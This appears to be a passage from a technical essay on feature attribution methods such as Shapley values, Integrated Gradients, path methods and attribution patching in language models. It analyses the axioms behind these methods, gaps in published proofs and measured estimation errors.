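Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, claimed that symmetry was redundant in a related list of axioms, one of which requires that a feature's score not fall if its contribution to every group rises. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) refutes this with a method that adds features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in output. For x₁·x₂·x₃, this method gives all the credit to whichever feature comes last, which violates symmetry, yet it satisfies the other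 axioms.

Shapley's proof already builds scores up from atoms. The atoms are unanimity games, each of which has value 1 when every member of a set T is present and 0 otherwise. Completeness, dummy and symmetry fix the scores of these games, and linearity extends them to all other games. One could also stipulate that the members of T share the value equally, instead of deriving this from the axioms. Other functions, such as indicator functions, could also serve as atoms.

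### Monomials as atoms for Integrated Gradients

A game built from a baseline and an input contains the model's output at only 2ᵈ points, the corners of the box between them. The models x₁²·x₂ and x₁·x₂ agree at all four corners of the box from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Baseline Shapley can't distinguish them there. Integrated Gradients can, because it uses the slopes between the corners. Its atoms are monomials, products of powers such as

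(x₁ − x′₁)^m₁ · (x₂ − x′₂)^m₂

On the straight line from baseline to input, every factor grows in proportion to t. Differentiating with respect to feature i brings down the exponent mᵢ and leaves t to the power m − 1, where m is the sum of all the exponents. Integrating this power of t from 0 to 1 gives 1/m, so feature i receives the fraction mᵢ/m of the monomial's value. For x₁²·x₂ the fractions are (2/3, 1/3), while Baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2) because it doesn't depend on the exponents. The two methods give the same result if every exponent is 1.

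In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer to divide a monomial's credit among its variables in proportion to their exponents, and they call an equal split "naive". For example, with a zero baseline and the input (2, 2), the monomial x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ equals 2¹⁰¹. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a hundred times as much credit as x₂ because x₁ appears a hundred times in the product and x₂ appears once.

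But exponents can depend on which quantity the data records. Suppose a model prices a square plot of land by multiplying its area by a price per square metre. If the data contains the plot's side length, the model squares it, and Integrated Gradients gives the side length 2/3 of the credit. If the data contains the area, Integrated Gradients gives the area 1/2. Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 in both cases.

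Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the rule for monomials to other models using Taylor series, which approximate a smooth function by longer and longer sums of monomials. They require the scores of these sums to approach the score of the function. Linearity, the rule for monomials and this continuity condition together leave Integrated Gradients as the only possible method for analytic functions, functions that equal their Taylor series near every point.

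ReLU networks have kinks, so they aren't analytic. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with a smooth curve and let the curve approach the ReLU. The smooth network's Integrated Gradients scores then approach those of the original network, unless the straight line from the baseline to the input runs along a kink. That happens for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on that line, so Integrated Gradients is undefined for this input, although the smooth versions give (1/2, 1/2).

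### From shared costs to path methods

Both methods come from economics. If several towns build a joint water system, the cost depends on how much water each of them wants, and they need a rule for dividing it. Aumann and Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968) extended Shapley's approach to games with so many players that no single one matters, and derived an explicit formula for some of these games. Their 1974 book developed the theory. Under their formula, the towns' demands grow from zero in proportion, and each town pays, for each unit of water, the average marginal cost along the way. This is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Baseline Shapley is another rule, known as Shapley–Shubik, in which the towns join one at a time in random order, each with its whole demand.

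Sundararajan and Najmi connect Shapley values to Integrated Gradients by dividing each feature's change into n steps and applying the Shapley value to the steps. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1), x₁ scores 1/2 with one step, 7/12 with two and 0.65 with ten, and its score approaches the Integrated Gradients score of 2/3 as n grows. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, revealed each feature gradually by narrowing a distribution around its actual value. With more steps, the scores similarly moved from those of SHAP towards those of a continuous path.

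A path method generalizes Integrated Gradients. Choose any curve γ(t) that leads from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1, and give feature i the score

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

The integrand is the part of the output's rate of change at time t that comes from feature i's movement. The integrands for all features add up to the output's total rate of change, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Path methods also satisfy linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

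These axioms allow many different scores. For x₁²·x₂, the path x₁ = t, x₂ = tᵏ gives x₁ a score of 2/(k + 2) and x₂ a score of k/(k + 2). The path is a straight line when k = 1 and gives the Shapley scores when k = 2. By changing k, we can give x₁ any share between 0 and 1.

Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, showed that the additive methods for dividing costs are averages of path methods. In an earlier working paper, Friedman states that the method must be additive and satisfy dummy, and that the average may include infinitely many paths. Baseline Shapley, for example, averages the d! paths along the edges of the box.

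### The gap in the 2017 theorem

Sundararajan and colleagues used Friedman's result in their 2017 argument for Integrated Gradients. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that among single paths, only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. They needed the restriction to single paths because, as they knew, Baseline Shapley also satisfies all five axioms. They avoided Baseline Shapley partly because it requires so many calls to the network. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features, even one Shapley path requires 10,000 calls, far more than Integrated Gradients needs.

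*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. His theorem also covers only monotone paths, along which each feature moves in only one direction. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must allow negative scores, and then non-monotone paths satisfy the axioms too.

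For the model x₁·x₂ with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), a path can go once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Along this path, feature x₁ scores −1, because it falls from 1 to 0 while x₂ is 1 and rises only while x₂ is 0. Feature x₂ scores 2. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but an average over monotone paths could never give x₁ a negative score here, because the model's output never falls when x₁ rises.

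Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no feature may score below 0. To use Friedman's theorem on a smooth model whose output sometimes falls, they add a linear function steep enough to make the sum rise everywhere. The theorem applies to the sum, and linearity lets them subtract the linear function's scores. So completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity allow only averages of monotone path methods. They leave open whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average of path methods of some kind.

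*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) had already included a similar condition, a non-negativity axiom, in a uniqueness result for functions that are the sum of a multilinear part (in which no feature has an exponent above 1) and an additive part.

The straight line is also not the only path that preserves symmetry. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that symmetry places no constraint on two features whose baseline or input values differ, so the path can bend. Two features that share both values must still move together, because if one lagged behind for a while, we could build a symmetric model that changes only during that stretch and gives the lagging feature more credit.

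Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example of such a path:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

This path is straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2) it bends because x₂ rises early. For the model x₁·x₂, the bent path gives scores of (0.4, 0.1), while Integrated Gradients gives (0.25, 0.25). Swapping the two input values swaps the scores, so a stronger symmetry axiom requiring this would not exclude the path either. Lerma and Lucas call their bent path artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a practical method that adapts its path to reduce noise, also satisfies symmetry. It generally violates linearity, because the path for a sum of two models can differ from the path for either model.

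Lerma and Lucas found a smaller gap in the proof of completeness, which assumed only that the model is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. The Cantor staircase function meets both conditions. It rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients would give its input a score of 0 rather than the 1 that completeness requires. Their corrected proof requires a limit on how steep the model can be and a gradient at almost every point of the path.

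### Four repaired characterizations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn collect four sets of assumptions, each of which Integrated Gradients alone satisfies.

| Candidates | Assumptions | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
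| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Analytic functions; ReLU networks if we add non-decreasing positivity |
| All attribution methods | Linearity, the monomial rule, continuity for Taylor series | Analytic functions |

Affine scale invariance requires scores to stay the same when we change a feature's unit or zero point, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. We can always choose units and zero points so that every changed feature goes from 0 to 1. Symmetry forces the path to be straight in those units, and it stays straight when we convert back. The bent path above fails affine scale invariance because its shape depends on the size of each feature's change, which depends on the units.

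Proportionality requires that if a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (180, 36), a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives (170, 46). The axiom is natural if the features are amounts of money from two investors. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit it looks less natural for machine learning, where few models just add up amounts of the same thing.

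Symmetric monotonicity compares slopes. If one model's slope in feature i is never greater than another model's slope in feature j, anywhere between baseline and input, then i's score per unit of change may not exceed j's. Equal slopes must therefore earn equal scores per unit. With a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), this is enough to derive the 2/3 for x₁²·x₂:

1. The model x₂³/3 uses only x₂, so dummy and completeness give x₂ a score of 1/3.
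2. The slope of x₁·x₂² in x₁ is x₂², which is also the slope of x₂³/3 in x₂. So x₁ scores 1/3 in x₁·x₂², and completeness leaves 2/3 for x₂.
3. The slope of x₁²·x₂ in x₁ is 2x₁x₂, which is also the slope of x₁·x₂² in x₂. So x₁ scores 2/3 in x₁²·x₂, and x₂ scores 1/3.

Baseline Shapley violates the axiom at step 2, where it gives x₁ a score of 1/2. Still, its supporters could reasonably object that the axiom compares a slope per euro of income with a slope per year of age.

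Demand monotonicity is an axiom that favors Baseline Shapley over Integrated Gradients. It requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature's value must not lower its score. Integrated Gradients violates this for min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, where feature x₁ scores 0.9 at (0.9, 1) but 0 at (1.1, 1). Sundararajan and Najmi use demand monotonicity, affine scale invariance and the four standard axioms to characterize Baseline Shapley. Their proof reduces attribution to cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues criticize this step in the companion result for Integrated Gradients, because a method can satisfy the axioms used there and still assign negative costs.

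The choice between the two methods thus depends on axioms that few people held before they saw the theorems. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any method is best for every purpose, and suggest using the less common axioms to decide where Integrated Gradients is suitable.

### Changing coordinates inside a network

Another argument for the straight line applies to a network's hidden layers. The values in such a layer form a vector, and the axes we use to describe it are often arbitrary. *Interpretability*, a post from the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that we should be able to rotate the axes until one of them points from the baseline to the actual vector. All the credit should then go to that axis, since the vector differs from the baseline only along it.

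A path that bends violates this requirement. Suppose the vector goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through (1, 0). Let u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 measure movement along the diagonal and w = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 measure movement across it. Although w is 0 at both ends, this path gives w a score of 1/2 and u a score of −1/2 for the function u·w. The straight line gives both a score of 0.

The argument depends on keeping the same curve when we rotate the axes. If we chose a new monotone path in the new coordinates, w would never move and always score 0. The post's proof sketch also relies on Friedman's theorem without the positivity axiom.

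Independence from the axes also doesn't select the straight line by itself. Lundstrom and colleagues describe conductance, a method for scoring hidden neurons. It follows the curve that the hidden values trace while the network's input moves in a straight line. That curve doesn't depend on the axes either, but it can bend and even turn back. To exclude it, we must also require that a direction with no net change gets no credit, even if the network used that direction along the way.

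The argument is weak for ordinary inputs, because a rotated mixture of income and age isn't a meaningful axis the way each is on its own. Even for hidden layers, Apollo Research has no principled way to choose a baseline. If we use each layer's average as its baseline, the scores may not add up from one layer to the next, since passing one layer's average forward usually doesn't produce the next layer's average.

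### The value function comes first

Shapley's theorem takes a game v as given. To apply it to a model f, we must first define v by deciding what the model outputs when some features are absent, and the theorem doesn't determine that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many possible choices make the uniqueness result "meaningless" for explaining models. That goes a little too far, since the theorem still settles how to divide the credit once we have chosen v. But it can't justify choosing SHAP over a method that applies the Shapley value to a different v.

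The guarantee also no longer holds if we apply the Shapley value to parts of a network separately, as Deep SHAP does. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then the result by x₃, the layer-by-layer version gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

Three value functions are common. Baseline Shapley takes the values of absent features from a single reference input. The other two average the model's output over data. The marginal value function draws the absent features regardless of the present ones, while the conditional value function uses only data that match the present ones. Sarpong and Commey note that these two agree only if the features are independent.

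An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows how much they can differ. The model is f = x₂², which does not depend on x₁. Nearly all the data are split equally between the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2), whose outputs are 1 and 4. The prediction to explain is for a very rare input, (5, 5), whose output is 25. The average output is about 2.5.

| Value function | No features | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both | Scores |
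|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | (0, 24) |
| Baseline (1, 2) | 4 | 4 | 25 | 25 | (0, 21) |
| Marginal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | (0, 22.5) |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | (11.25, 11.25) |

As with the lender's postcode, the conditional version gives the unused x₁ half the credit, because x₁ = 5 occurs only together with x₂ = 5. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem. In the conditional game x₁ isn't a dummy player, even though the model never uses it. (Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional scores violate linearity, but only because they leave the unused feature out of the game when they score each part of a sum.)

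The case for the conditional version is that it never runs the model on impossible inputs. To find the marginal value of x₁ alone, we must run the model on (5, 1) and (5, 2), which never occur. Sundararajan and colleagues worried in 2017 that such mixtures, unlike anything in the network's training data, might distort Shapley scores. Consider a second model, g = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 5). The extra term is 0 for all three inputs that occur, so f and g make identical predictions on them. The conditional scores are therefore the same for both models, but the marginal scores change from (0, 22.5) for f to (−7, 29.5) for g, entirely because of g's outputs on inputs that never occur.

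A defender of the marginal version can reply that g uses x₁ and f doesn't. That difference will matter if the data change.

Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received non-zero conditional scores. They also point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements would make all ten scores identical, because every measurement would then be unique and any single feature would identify the patient and therefore the prediction. Whichever feature comes first would get all the credit, and each is equally likely to come first. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients must be.

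Marginal scores avoid the estimation problem, but we still have to choose whether to draw the absent features together, from one row of data, or separately. Suppose the model is x₁·x₂ and the data are (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the model outputs 1. The average output is 1/2 if we draw whole rows, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the features, and 1/4 if we draw each feature separately, which leaves 3/4.

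The baseline version needs no data distribution, and Sundararajan and Najmi value it because the user can choose the comparison. For instance, a rejected loan applicant can't change their age, so the user can choose a baseline with the same age. Age then scores 0, and all the credit goes to things the applicant could change, such as whether they have a diploma. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline, and the reader has to keep it in mind. In the example above, x₂ scores 24 with one ordinary input as the baseline and 21 with the other. If there is no reason to prefer either, we can average over baselines drawn from the data, which gives 22.5, the marginal score.

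## Where methods coincide and how far apart they can be

The uniqueness theorems leave us with a choice between methods, but for some models the choice makes no difference. To find these models, we can write several methods in the same form. Each multiplies the change in a feature, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, by an average of the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. They differ in where they take the average:

- Gradient×Input uses the derivative at the input alone, with a zero baseline.
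- Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from baseline to input.
- Occlusion averages it while only feature i moves and all the other features keep their actual values, as Ancona and colleagues noted in 2017.
- Baseline Shapley averages it along every edge of the box on which only feature i moves, with the weights from Shapley's formula.

If the derivative is the same everywhere between baseline and input, all four methods must agree. Some of them also agree under weaker conditions:

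| Model | Methods with equal scores |
|---|---|
| Linear network, zero baseline | Gradient×Input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Baseline Shapley |
| No interactions between features | Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley |
| ReLU network without biases, zero baseline | Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, ε-LRP |
| ReLU network with biases | Gradient×Input, ε-LRP |
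| Linear in each feature separately | Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley |
| Linear in each feature separately, zero baseline | Gradient×Input, occlusion |

### Linear and additive models

In a linear model, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b, the derivative for feature i is aᵢ everywhere, so all four methods give aᵢxᵢ with a zero baseline. DeepLIFT gives the same scores because it replaces only the slopes of nonlinear units, and a linear network has none. In their 2019 paper, Ancona and colleagues state that the methods that need less computation give exact Shapley values on linear models with a zero baseline. With any other baseline, Gradient×Input still gives aᵢxᵢ, while the others give aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

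DeepLIFT needs the network itself to be linear. A linear function is not enough, as the network that subtracts B's output from A's showed.

Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley also agree on additive models, f(x) = h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d), where each hᵢ can be any smooth function. All three give feature i the score hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x′ᵢ). Any other method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity gives the same score, because completeness and dummy fix the scores for each one-feature part and linearity adds them up. Gradient×Input no longer agrees. For x₁² at x₁ = 1 with a baseline of 0, it gives 2 instead of 1.

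Additive models are also the only ones whose scores can predict what happens when we remove several features at once. In 2017 Ancona and colleagues proposed a test called sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. Only occlusion's scores pass for n = 1. For them to pass for n = 2 as well, the drop for each pair must equal the sum of its two single drops. If a pair interacts, its drop differs from that sum, and one score per feature can't record the difference.

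"Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for deep neural networks" tested how closely the sum of the attributions for a group of n features correlates with the change in the network's output when those features are removed, using 100 random groups for each n. Occlusion did best for single features, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better for large groups. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, and in effect added up the contributions of the words, all the methods coincided and the correlation was close to perfect for almost every group size.

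### ReLU networks without biases

A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every unit's value by t, so f(tx) = t·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

t · ∂f/∂xᵢ (tx) = t · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x)

The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to x, so its average over that line equals the gradient at x. This makes Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equal to Gradient×Input, which is complete in this case.

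ε-LRP is the version of LRP that adds a tiny constant ε to avoid division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that both ε-LRP and DeepLIFT amount to Gradient×Input with a modified slope at each nonlinear unit. ε-LRP uses the unit's output divided by its input. For a ReLU this ratio is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, exactly like the true slope. ε-LRP therefore equals Gradient×Input on any ReLU network, provided that biases receive their share of the score and ε is negligible. DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input. Without biases, every unit is 0 at the zero baseline, so DeepLIFT uses the same ratio as ε-LRP.

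A network without biases can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 1), these four methods all give (3, 0), while occlusion gives (2, 0) and Baseline Shapley gives (2.5, 0.5). This agreement also explains why Integrated Gradients jumped just like the plain gradient on min(x₁, x₂), which needs no biases either. On the saturating model 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which does have biases, Integrated Gradients gave 1 and the plain gradient gave 0.

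The same argument covers functions that scale with other powers of t. If f(tx) = tᵏ·f(x) with k above 0, Integrated Gradients equals Gradient×Input divided by k. The function x₁²·x₂ has k = 3, which is why its Integrated Gradients scores, (2/3, 1/3), were a third of its Gradient×Input scores, (2, 1). LayerNorm, a step in Transformers that rescales a vector to a standard size, has k = 0 because doubling its input leaves its output unchanged, so the Gradient×Input scores for its output always add up to 0.

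*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that the modified-slope analysis leaves out αβ-LRP, a family of rules that treats positive and negative contributions separately. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), ε-LRP gives (3, −1). The αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions and gives (2, 0).

### Functions linear in each feature separately

The function x₁·x₂ is linear in each feature when the other stays fixed. On sums of such products, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both split each product equally among its features, as follows from the monomial rule. The multilinear extension, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972, connects the two methods for every other model too.

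Suppose each feature takes its actual value with probability pᵢ and its baseline value otherwise, independently of the rest. Let F(p₁, …, p_d) be the model's expected output. F is linear in each pᵢ, and at the corners, where every pᵢ is 0 or 1, it equals the value function v. Now apply Integrated Gradients to F, moving all the probabilities together from 0 to 1. When they equal t, the derivative with respect to pᵢ is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over random groups S. A particular group with s members has probability tˢ(1 − t)^(d−1−s), and

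∫₀¹ tˢ (1 − t)^(d−1−s) dt = s! (d − s − 1)! / d!

This is the weight in Shapley's formula. Baseline Shapley is therefore always Integrated Gradients applied to F, a version of the model that has the same outputs at the corners of the box and interpolates between them. If f is linear in each feature, F is f with its features rescaled, and the two methods agree. For x₁²·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), F is p₁·p₂, which drops the square, so the Baseline Shapley scores are (1/2, 1/2).

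Shapley values are not the only scores that satisfy completeness, dummy, symmetry, linearity and continuity. Dividing each feature's change into two steps, as Sundararajan and Najmi did, gives different scores that also satisfy all five axioms. Ancona and colleagues' 2019 claim that only Shapley values satisfy them is therefore false in general. It relies on Sun and Sundararajan's theorem, which doesn't cover all models.

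### How occlusion counts interactions

Occlusion agrees with Gradient×Input on these functions when the baseline is zero, because removing a feature moves the output along a straight line. It usually disagrees with Baseline Shapley, and the weights w(T) from Shapley's proof show by how much. The output minus its baseline value is the sum of all the weights. Returning feature i to its baseline removes the weight of every group that contains i, so

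Occlusion: φᵢ = Σ w(T)

Baseline Shapley: φᵢ = Σ w(T) / |T|

where both sums run over the groups T that contain i. Occlusion gives the whole of an interaction to every feature in it, and so counts an interaction among five features five times.

In the credit-score example, the weights were 4 for income, 2 for debts and 4 for the pair. Occlusion counts the pair's weight for both features, so it gives income 8 and debts 6. These add up to 14, although the score rose by only 10. A negative weight on the pair makes the total too low instead, which is why occlusion gave both features of max(x₁, x₂) a score of 0.

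### How close the axioms keep a method to Gradient×Input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau claim that the axioms force every method towards Gradient×Input, even on models where the methods don't coincide. They assume completeness, dummy and linearity, and argue as follows:

1. Choose any point x₀ and write f(z) = f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(z − x₀) + R(z). This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and R is the part of f that its straight-line approximation misses.
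2. By linearity, we can score the parts separately and add up the results.
3. The constant terms use no feature, so they score 0. The linear part gives feature i a score of ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).
4. Whatever else the method gives feature i must come from its score for R.

If x₀ is the input and the baseline is zero, step 3 gives Gradient×Input, and the method differs from it only by its scores for R. To limit those scores, Taimeskhanov and Garreau add a Lipschitz condition: if two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, their score vectors may be at most L·ε apart. They also restrict every feature to values between 0 and 1. R is then never larger than d·M/2, where M is the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. M measures how fast the gradient can change. The gap between the method's scores and the scores in step 3 is therefore at most

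L · d · M / 2

The proof is correct, but the bound can be very loose. For example, Baseline Shapley on x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline gives (1/2, 1/2), while Gradient×Input gives (2, 1), a gap of 1.58. The Hessian is largest at (1, 1), where its norm is 1 + √5, or about 3.24. With two features, L is 2 for Baseline Shapley, so the bound is 2 · 2 · 3.24 / 2, or about 6.5. Even the actual gap is large compared with the Shapley scores, which form a vector of length 0.71, so giving both features 0 would come closer to them than Gradient×Input does.

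The choice of x₀ is a bigger problem. The proof works for every point in the box, so it gives no special role to the input, where Gradient×Input takes its gradient. Other points give quite different approximations:

| Expansion point x₀ | Gradient at x₀ times change | Distance from Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1.58 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.71 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/4) | 0.25 |

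By the same theorem, Baseline Shapley is "close" to both (2, 1) and (0, 0). These points are 2.24 apart, so any bound that holds for every x₀ must be at least 1.12. Such a bound is informative only when the gradient is nearly constant, in which case the model is nearly linear and the methods almost coincide anyway.

The bound also gets looser with more features. A model with outputs between −1 and 1 can equal 1 at the input and −1 at the baseline. Completeness then requires the scores to add up to 2, so L must be at least 2/√d and the bound at least √d·M. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 388 times M. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks and then reducing the smoothing towards zero. But this makes the second derivative at the kinks grow without limit, so M and the bound do too.

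The previous bound doesn't cover Integrated Gradients, because tiny ripples in a model's output can have steep slopes and so violate the Lipschitz condition. The averages at the start of this section give a simpler bound that does. Each score is the feature's change times an average of the model's derivative with respect to that feature, so it can differ from Gradient×Input by at most the change times the range of that derivative over the box. For x₁²·x₂, the derivatives range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1, which limits the gap to 2.24. This bound doesn't depend on L and applies to every average of monotone path methods.

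### Activation patching and attribution patching

Researchers who study the inside of language models use the same first-order approximation to find which components matter for a behaviour. A component might be an individual neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens). Activation patching runs the model on one prompt and replaces a component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, for example one with two names swapped. The resulting change in the output is the component's effect. This is occlusion with the other prompt's activation as the baseline and the sign reversed.

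Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's gradient by its change in activation. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), this takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with the same Taylor expansion. If F is the output, a the activation and a + δ its replacement, then

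F(a + δ) − F(a) = ∇F(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. For example, if x₁ in x₁²·x₂ is treated as a component and patched from 1 to 0 while x₂ stays at 1, the true effect is −1, but the gradient estimate is −2. The second-order term, which uses the Hessian H, adds 1 and makes the estimate exact.

Zhang and Wang measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. For attribution patching it ran from 7% to 69%. They compared it with second-order corrections, in one step or five, and with Integrated Gradients computed separately for each component along its own path from a to a + δ. Five of their combinations show the pattern:

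| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

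The errors that remain on factual tasks are puzzling because, by completeness, Integrated Gradients with enough steps must exactly equal the activation-patching effect along a single component's path. Too few steps probably don't explain an error of 64%, since two different ways of approximating the integral give almost the same answer. The estimates and the reference measurements may describe slightly different interventions. If so, the largest figures overstate how badly the first-order estimate fails.

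*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found much smaller errors for single neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with a summed error of only 1.4 to 1.8% of the summed effects. We should expect small components to have smaller errors, since the second-order term shrinks with the square of the change. But the measure is also different, because it covers all the neurons in a layer instead of the top five components.

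Much of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched unit, and almost uncorrelated with it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that attribution patching did not become noticeably more accurate when LayerNorm, an obvious possible source of the error, was removed from GPT-2.

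Errors of this kind can change which components look important. One attention head in GPT-2 ranks 7th by its true effect on the names task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4. Even so, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads on that task. It did far worse on π0.5, a robot-control model, where *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two kinds of patching, which was not statistically significant. For changes to directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect where the true effect was negative.

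### What averaging the gradient changes

Averaging the gradient along each component's own path removes the error in principle, but Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters. In the Gemma-2-9B experiments, Zhang and colleagues applied it with eight points to 256 of a layer's 14,336 neurons, which took longer than patching every neuron in the layer exactly. They got better results by measuring 64 representative neurons exactly, shifting the other estimates by the median error, and using the remaining 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. The shift works because errors on the same prompt often share a sign. This method cut the error on factual prompts from 1.8% to 1.2% in little more than a second per layer.

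EAP-IG, a variant that needs less compute, moves the whole input from one prompt to the other and averages every component's gradient along the way. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between components. *MINAR* (2026) notes that EAP-IG with m steps takes m times as long as EAP, however many components there are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that EAP-IG is meant to avoid saturation.

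*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version for which averaging is essential because effects are measured by the KL divergence, which measures how much the patch changes the model's next-token probabilities. The divergence has its minimum, 0, at the unpatched run, so its gradient there is 0 and ordinary attribution patching would give every component a score of 0.

Adding steps doesn't make EAP-IG converge to activation patching, because EAP-IG moves all the components together. In x₁²·x₂, patching either feature separately changes the output by 1, while moving them together gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3. Inside a network, EAP-IG is also not exactly Integrated Gradients. It multiplies the average gradient by a component's total change, but hidden activations may not change at a steady rate, so the scores may not add up to the change in output.

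EAP-IG can still be good at finding circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce a behaviour. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) compares moving the input with interpolating each layer's activations separately. Moving the input scored higher in nine of eleven tests and tied in one. But a method that finds circuits well may still score single components inaccurately. Zhang and Wang found that GIM, a gradient method designed for finding circuits, estimated individual effects worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

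## Building an attribution from indicator functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness and the dummy axiom but keep linearity. They begin with the indicator functions of boxes, which output 1 if every feature lies in its own interval and 0 otherwise. These models are so simple that we can try to decide their scores directly.

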